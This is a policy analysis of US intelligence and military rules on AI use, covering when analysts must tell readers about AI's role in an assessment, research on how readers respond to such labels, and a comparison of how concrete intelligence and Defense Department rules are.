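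The ban on AI-only reports that carry no warning has a better chance of surviving through ICD 505, which requires the IC's Chief AI Officer to write a community-wide risk framework that incorporates, "at a minimum", the use restrictions in NSM-25 and its companion. If the officer did so, the ban became part of an IC policy with its own legal footing. An agency could argue that a Director's policy can't preserve restrictions the president has withdrawn. But NSPM-11 tells agencies to revise their policies *after* the new guidance arrives, which implies that existing policies stay in place until then. So the ban may still bind intelligence agencies, though it isn't safe to rely on that without seeing the risk framework.

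If the ban survives, it applies to free chatbots, because the exemption for free tools doesn't extend to the risk framework. An analyst could then be allowed to use a paragraph from a free chatbot without telling readers, but be required to warn them if a whole report is based on the chatbot's output.

ICD 505's notice rule doesn't depend on NSM-25. ODNI issued the directive under the National Security Act, the statute on the Director's AI policies, and Executive Order 12333. The directive refers to NSM-25 in several places, but not in the sentence on notices.

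The 2024 rule was still in force when the CIA's deputy director announced the agency's machine-written report in April 2026, about two months before the rescission. If the report relied solely on AI outputs, the rule required a warning to readers.

### Five degrees of use

The table shows how both rules apply to the brigade case, assuming that "IC data" includes assessments, the agency runs the tools itself and no security exception applies.

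| What the AI did | Notice under ICD 505 | Warning under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling | No, unless a correction changed the meaning | No |
| Translated an intercepted order | Yes on the translation; yes on the assessment if its judgment depends on the translation | Only if the assessment rests on that order alone and nobody checked the translation |
| Summarised 40 reports | Yes on the summary if it goes to anyone else; yes on the assessment if the analyst relied on it | Only if the analyst relied on nothing else |
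| Drafted the key judgment | Yes, if the model's conclusion shaped the analyst's | Only if the analyst checked no other evidence |
| Wrote the whole report | Yes | Yes, unless a person checked it against the evidence |

Even spelling correction can reverse a judgment, for example by changing "now deployed" to "not deployed". The analyst should reread the text and fix such an error rather than add a notice for readers.

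Translation shows why the type of tool matters less than how the analyst uses it. An intercepted order might contain a verb that can mean either "deploy" or "move out for training". Machine translation has to give one meaning, and the reader of an English assessment will never know there was another. If the judgment depends on that verb, the reader needs to know that its meaning came from machine translation. If a linguist has checked the passage, the judgment rests on the linguist's reading, and the case for telling the reader about the machine translation is much weaker.

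In the case that worries me most, from the row on key judgments, an analyst reads only the machine summary, finds the machine's draft convincing and signs it. The agency may describe the product as human-reviewed because a person approved the text. But the analyst has seen only AI outputs, so the assessment arguably rests on them alone. A warning to readers would be right despite the analyst's signature.

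### A notice for the brigade assessment

"AI was used in this product" would probably satisfy ICD 505, which sets no minimum content for a notice. But the sentence would be true whether AI only checked the spelling or wrote a report that nobody had read. Xexéo, writing about academic publishing, calls such statements "often true but weak" and proposes describing several things separately, including how the text was produced, how people evaluated it, how much control they kept and what records remain. The separation is useful because a paragraph can have complete records without proper review, or come from a model and still have been reviewed very carefully. However, the proposal is untested beyond an example based on the paper itself, and labelling every paragraph this way would be too much for most intelligence readers.

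A notice for the brigade assessment might read:

> Software detected eight launchers in the satellite image, and an imagery specialist confirmed seven of them. A language model summarised 40 reports and drafted the first version of the main judgment. Its summary left out six reports of an annual exercise, but the analyst found them and took them into account. The analyst has read 15 of the 40 reports and relies on the summary for the other 25, so this assessment may miss evidence in them. The analyst is responsible for the judgment and can answer questions about it.

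The part about the 25 unread reports helps the reader most, because it shows where a mistake could be. At five minutes each, someone could read them in a little over two hours. A customer deciding whether to strike the garrison may well want to wait for that, though one who is only following the brigade's movements probably won't.

Version numbers and prompts are left out because they can go in the citations. For a one-paragraph warning, one sentence would be enough: "The analyst has read 15 of 40 reports and relies on a machine summary for the rest."

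### How readers react to disclosure

Most people who object to notices about AI use expect them to make readers distrust good work, and there is solid evidence for this. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including analysts, professors and investment funds. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who didn't, and changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect. But trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. An agency that stays silent to protect its reputation therefore risks a greater loss of trust if inspectors or journalists later find out.

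Part of the problem may be that readers assume AI did more of the work than it did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Altay and Gilardi traced it to readers' assumption that AI had written the headline entirely, without supervision. A notice that states what people did could correct that assumption, though Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that some of the penalty would remain.

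The effect on true headlines is a drawback. If a label makes people doubt everything equally, they become more suspicious but no better at spotting errors.

*"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (Toff and Simon, 2025) reports an experiment in which American readers found news articles less trustworthy when a label attributed them to AI, even though they didn't rate the articles as less accurate. Listing the sources behind an article largely offset the loss of trust. This is an argument for putting an intelligence product's AI notice close to its source summary statement, so that readers see AI's part and the evidence together.

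Other readers barely react to an AI label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the message changed participants' views or how accurate they thought it was. So a bare label can't be relied on to make people read more critically.

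*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and source-checking among 40 people who read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how AI had contributed. Trust fell only with the detailed account. Participants checked sources more often with either kind of disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one. With only 40 participants, the result is only suggestive, but some loss of trust may come with more source-checking, which matters more to an intelligence agency than trust does.

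These participants all judged news, policy messages or other people's work, not secret assessments. A cabinet member usually can't open the reports behind an assessment but can ask a briefer about them. Senior readers may also have very little patience for a paragraph about software.

### Keeping notices from becoming boilerplate

The risk that AI labels become boilerplate seems to me a more serious objection to them than lost trust. If agencies put AI into most of their analytic tools, nearly every product will qualify for a label, and readers will stop noticing it. Suppose AI helped with 90 of 100 assessments, and ten of those 90 rest on machine summaries that nobody checked. Before seeing any label, a reader should put the chance of an unchecked summary at 10%. If all 90 carry the words "AI was used", seeing the label raises that chance only to 10 in 90, or about 11%, so the reader learns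 almost nothing from it. A label used only on the ten unchecked products would show readers which ones they were.

This favours two levels of notice. An agency could tell customers once, in a standing statement, which routine tools it uses. A product would then mention AI only when a judgment depends on something a machine did and no person checked, or when a machine wrote the whole text. The standing statement might not satisfy ICD 505 for work that AI "substantially influenced" and people then checked. The agency would still need to put a brief mark on those products, or get ODNI to agree that the statement is enough.

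Two levels would also reduce the risk of revealing methods. A statement such as "The analyst has not read 25 of the 40 reports" gives the customer a good deal of information about the assessment while revealing very little to an adversary about the agency's software.

Agencies could test how their own readers respond to notices about AI use by giving experienced staff old assessments with no notice, a generic notice or a specific one. They would first remove important evidence from half of the assessments. A good notice would lead readers to question those assessments more often, without making them much more doubtful about the rest.

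## How concrete the rules are compared with military guidance

ICD 505 requires that readers be told about AI's role in a product, but it does not specify who must tell them. The US military has rules for people who act on a machine's output, including when a mistake can kill someone. Those rules help show whether intelligence guidance could be more concrete.

### Six questions to ask of a rule

A rule is concrete if people can tell from its text who must do what, and whether they have done it. Six questions bring this out:

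1. Who has to act?
2. What observable act does the rule require?
3. What triggers the duty?
4. What threshold separates enough from too little?
5. What record does the act leave?
6. Who checks, and what happens if something is wrong?

For each question, a clause scores 2 if its text gives an answer an outsider could apply. It scores 1 if the answer depends on an undefined word or on another office's decision, and 0 if there is no answer. A clause also gets credit for checks elsewhere in the same document. The maximum total is 12.

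Another careful reader could score several of these rules a point higher or lower. A high score also doesn't mean a rule is wise, because a pointless but concrete order, such as one to print every assessment on blue paper, would score very high.

### The military texts

The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

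Most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the group. Each group must verify seven things, including the scope for human judgment, the safety of the design and the state of the legal review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems from this senior review.

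It also reproduces the five AI ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. AI in weapons must be consistent with all five.

Doctrine, the military's guidance on how to do its work, is less binding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Intelligence Series* describes joint doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". An older edition of *JP 2-0*, the main joint text on intelligence, includes the principle "Accept the Risk of Predicting Adversary Intentions". That edition was archived in 2017, and the current one may word the principle differently. The Army has its own publication on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4*, from January 2020.

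### What changed in 2025 and 2026

An executive order of September 2025 gave the department a second name, the Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department's AI policy then shifted towards speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's account of the department's AI strategy memo, quotes the phrase "speed wins". The memo requires the chief digital and AI officer to measure how fast key projects deploy AI and calls for monthly reports on the results.

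In June 2026 the White House gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and there was no public sign of a new text by early December. The 2023 version therefore remains the best guide to the rules, though the department could replace it at any time.

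Senator Mark Kelly, who wrote the labelling rule in the Senate's intelligence bill, also added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, though its approval doesn't make them law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

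The closest match to the IC's AI rules would be a military rule on how staff officers may use a language model, for example to summarise reports. Individual services may have one, but two recent Pentagon measures cover other work. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on guidance for programmers that took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial of AI in classification work. The comparison below therefore uses Directive 3000.09's clause on operator training, which at least concerns how people prepare to judge a machine's output.

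### Eight clauses scored

| Clause | Who | Act | Trigger | Threshold | Record | Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC: probability table (ICD 203) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| IC: AI citation fields (ICS 206-01) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| IC: notice of AI use (ICD 505) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| IC: when a human is required (2020 Framework) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
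| Military: "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Directive 3000.09) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Military: responsibility (2020 ethical principles) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Military: predicting intentions (older JP 2-0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Military: operator training (Directive 3000.09) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

**The probability table** loses only one point. An analyst who expresses likelihood must choose a listed term with a set percentage range, and any reader can see which term was chosen. Evaluators check products against the standard, but ICD 203 sets no penalty for a breach.

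**The AI citation fields** specify what the analyst should write about a tool, and the citation itself serves as the record. The trigger scores 1 because the fields probably don't apply when a model reads secret reports. The threshold also scores 1 because an analyst can complete every field without showing that the tool was good enough to rely on. As with the probability table, evaluators can mark a product down, but there is no set penalty.

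**The notice rule** doesn't identify who must act, and it only partly answers the other five questions. It offers a watermark only as an example of the required act, and it doesn't define "IC data" or "substantially". The notice itself is the only record, so a decision to omit one goes unrecorded. ICD 505's audits might catch a tool that fails to add a watermark, but probably not an analyst who leaves it off.

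The Framework includes a question about when a human is required, but it doesn't assign anyone to answer it, set a scale for the answer or name a reviewer. The question gets 1 for the act because someone could write an answer, 1 for the trigger because the answer depends on risk, and 1 for the record because the Framework also covers documentation.

**"Appropriate levels of human judgment"** scores well on people and triggers because the directive names the officials who must design weapons to allow this judgment, and its glossary defines the weapons. The glossary doesn't define "appropriate", so the act and the threshold score 1 each. The record scores 1 because officials must document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, but not how much judgment its operators will exercise. The check scores 2 because a weapon that fails the senior review can't go ahead, though it would score 1 for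 a semi-autonomous weapon, which skips that review.

**The responsibility principle** commits department personnel to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing, deploying and using AI. The trigger is clear, but "personnel" covers a vast workforce, nobody can observe care directly, and the principle creates no record. It scores 1 for the check because the senior review covers consistency with the ethical principles, but only for weapons.

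The doctrinal principle requires only one visible act, a prediction. Its score is based on the principle's wording alone, without the explanation doctrine gives beneath it, so the score understates how concrete doctrine is as a whole. Still, ICD 203's accuracy standard turns much the same idea into a fuller duty.

**The training clause** requires the heads of the military departments and a few others to certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do. It sets no date for the certification, although the senior review examines training before fielding. The training again aims for an "appropriate" level of judgment.

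### Where the expected pattern fails

The scores partly support the expectation that intelligence rules are specific about what a page must show, and military rules about who approves and tests a system. The four IC clauses earn six of a possible eight points for leaving a record, and the four military clauses earn three. For checks, the military clauses earn five points and the IC clauses three. The eight clauses were picked by hand, so they can't show which side is stricter overall, and the near-equal totals of 28 and 25 mean very little.

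The pattern has several exceptions. The IC's most concrete rule about what appears on the page dates from 2015 and isn't about AI, while its notice rule, written for AI, is one of the vaguest in the table. The IC also has rules on approval and testing. Under ICD 505, an agency that waives a minimum safeguard must report the waiver within three days. Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need and sets no deadline for reporting the waiver. However, it names the one person who can grant the waiver, while ICD 505 does not.

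Military organisations also set rules for written analysis. The U.S. Air Force's *AFH14-133* (2017), a handbook for intelligence analysts, has sections on standards of analysis and on an Air Force analytic ombuds, and the Army's ATP 2-33.4 has an appendix on analytic standards.

The biggest exception is that the three senior officials named as the military's approvers might never see the AI that did most to select a target, such as the missile brigade. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to the launcher detector on an analyst's screen. If engineers built the same detector into a weapon to point out possible targets, the weapon would normally count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chose what to hit. The directive's rules on testing and human judgment would then apply, but those officials still wouldn't have to approve the weapon.

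CSIS would close this gap by treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Senator Ruben Gallego raised the same issue in a letter to the department, asking how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by targeting recommendations (Gallego (2026)). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions over a complete rewrite. The drawback of CSIS's wider definition is that almost any intelligence about a possible target could then go through a weapons review. A narrower rule could cover only software that ranks or recommends specific targets, and exclude a model that summarises reports on a brigade's routine.

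Neither the intelligence standards nor the military guidance sets a minimum reliability for tools. The percentages in ICD 203's table define terms for likelihood, and a judgment can use those terms correctly and still be wrong. The military directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and "acceptable levels" of risk. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds but doesn't set any thresholds itself.

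### Two military ideas an intelligence agency could borrow

Directive 3000.09 handles deception better than ICD 505. It requires testers to show that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures, and it lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure. ICD 505's testing clause requires agencies to look for unexpected shifts in performance, at intervals they choose. An agency could comply and never find out whether the detector can tell a real launcher from an inflatable one.

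The other idea is a rule for when a weapon must stop. If it can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input. Similarly, a summarising model could leave out any sentence it couldn't connect to a particular report, or prompt the analyst to decide what to do. The claim that such brigades usually leave for three weeks each autumn would then never have reached the draft without a warning.

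### How to examine a machine's answer

None of the eight clauses includes instructions for examining a machine's output. Directive 3000.09 addresses this indirectly, by requiring that weapon controls be easy for trained operators to understand and show the system's status, and that operators learn the limits of the system's autonomy. These requirements prepare operators to doubt a machine in general, but they include no procedure for checking whether a particular object it has just marked as a launcher is one.

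ICD 203 has procedures for doubting a conclusion, such as identifying assumptions and alternatives, but they were designed for an analyst's own reasoning. The 2020 Framework suggests two points where a person could step in but doesn't describe what that person should do. ATP 2-33.4 has one appendix on automation support and another on analysts' cognitive limits and habits. Those are the right two subjects to combine, but the Army published the appendices before language models could write a usable summary.

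A more concrete rule might read:

> Before a judgment based on a machine summary goes to review, its author opens a quarter of the underlying reports, chosen at random. The author lists them in the file and notes anything important that the summary missed. The reviewer returns any draft that has no list.

This would score 12. In the brigade case it means opening ten reports, which would reveal the exercise most of the time. An analyst could cheat by opening files without reading them, but the software would record that each was on screen for only four seconds.

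The rule works badly for a large collection. A quarter of 4,000 reports is 1,000, which at five minutes each would take more than 83 hours. An agency would need a different threshold for that case, and another for a ten-minute warning. After writing a few of these exceptions, a drafter might well be tempted to replace them all with vague wording such as "an appropriate number".

### The case for "appropriate"

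CNAS (2023), a think tank that annotated the directive, points out that the phrase about human judgment had not changed since 2012 and was central to the US position in United Nations talks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, complained in 2023 that the new version again failed to explain it.

There is a decent argument for leaving it open, because no single number of checks or minutes would suit every case. Planners of a strike on a garrison may have days, while the crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, so people exercise most of their judgment when they decide to switch on the automatic defences. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, also argues that "human judgment" is a better phrase than "human in the loop", because "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons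 don't have. For example, nobody supervises a homing missile throughout its flight.

The same argument applies to analysis, but it supports vague wording only in the highest-level guidance. At lower levels, someone has to decide what is appropriate for each kind of task. Directive 3000.09 provides for this by requiring two senior officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethical principles into practice.

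Outsiders can't easily tell how well that has gone. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Allies show signs of the same gap. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine did not yet include any.

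Vague rules are also likely to get less attention than concrete ones. The department's AI strategy requires monthly figures on how fast projects move, and it gives officials seven days to justify a refusal to share data. A programme manager who has to report on speed every month, but has only general instructions to be careful, will probably pay more attention to speed. Intelligence agencies could easily end up in the same position, since ICD 505 directs them to accelerate the adoption of AI but lets them decide how much checking is enough.

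### Analysts under both sets of rules

Several intelligence agencies, including the DIA and the NSA, belong to the Defense Department as well as the IC. If a DIA analyst writes the brigade assessment, ICD 203, ICD 206 and ICD 505 all apply. Directive 3000.09 applies to the DIA too, but has little to do with an analyst who isn't building or using a weapon. But the department's ethical principles also apply to the analyst's work, because they cover the use of AI generally.

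These rules are mostly cumulative. ICD 505 makes the analyst answerable but sets no standard of care, while the Defense Department's principle requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A DIA analyst who signs a machine draft without reading the reports has arguably breached that principle, in addition to any breach of ICD 203. A CIA analyst who does the same is subject only to the IC's rules.

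The same tool can also fall under different rules depending on the question. ODNI exempts the department's ordinary chatbot from ICD 505 when a DIA employee asks it about leave, but not when the same employee asks it about missile brigades for an assessment. The screen may look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know the rule.

*The Limits of Intuition*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that the IC's standards have gained acceptance only in the national agencies and in the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations in a region or a field such as cyber. It attributes this to a belief that careful tradecraft is only for strategic questions. It also warns that people may think adopting the standards would require the Army to copy the agencies' layers of review. A battalion's intelligence officer with ten minutes, too little time to convene an evaluation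 board, can still separate what a sensor recorded from what it might mean.

A commander could miss important information when an assessment passes between organisations with different rules. Suppose the DIA sends the brigade assessment to a combatant command with a clear notice that nobody has read 25 of the 40 reports. A staff officer there turns it into one slide and leaves out the notice. The officer has probably broken no rule, because ICD 505 binds IC elements and a command's planning staff usually isn't one. The commander then decides whether to strike without seeing the warning. The department could prevent this with a short rule that any AI notice must stay with the judgment it describes.

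### The analyst's accountability and the commander's

Directive 3000.09 is clearer than ICD 505 about who is responsible. It says that people who authorise the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Those standards exist outside the directive, and serious breaches can lead to criminal trials. A commander is responsible for what the force does with an assessment, while an analyst is responsible for the assessment itself. An analyst who misjudges a brigade in good faith usually faces a correction, a difficult meeting or a poor appraisal.

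Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates committed. This applies if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Legal systems differ on the details, especially on how much a commander should have known.

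The doctrine fits AI errors awkwardly because a detector isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If it mistakes a row of fuel trucks for launchers and an officer honestly believes the result, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. It is then more useful to ask whether the commander's own decision was reasonable. Military law generally judges that by the information available at the time, including what the intelligence staff passed on.

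Intelligence analysts have no equivalent doctrine. Under ICD 505, a supervisor who approves a machine-drafted assessment may have to explain it, but the directive contains no "should have known" test. An agency could borrow one for internal reviews, under which a supervisor should have known that a summary was unreliable if the agency's own testing had shown it and the results were easy to find.

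It would be a mistake to copy the military rules wholesale, because informing a decision is different from using force. An analyst's job is to give the right probability, whatever anyone does with it. A commander also has to weigh the consequences. Let *p* be the chance that the brigade has deployed, *b* the harm a strike would prevent if it has, and *c* the harm a strike would do if it hasn't. On a simple view, the strike makes sense only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

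*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a mistaken strike would be nine times as bad as a missed chance, *p* has to exceed 90%, so the analyst's 67% is far too low. Ordering another satellite pass does little harm if the analyst is wrong. If that harm is a ninth of the benefit of being right, *p* only has to exceed 10%, and 67% is more than enough.

An intelligence rule can't set one level of certainty at which an assessment becomes fit to use, because the analyst may not know whether the reader is choosing missiles or satellites. The analyst can state the probability and explain how much of the evidence a person has checked. A commander who reads that 25 reports remain unopened and strikes anyway knowingly accepts that risk. If the commander was never told, an inquiry would have to start with the people who left that information out.
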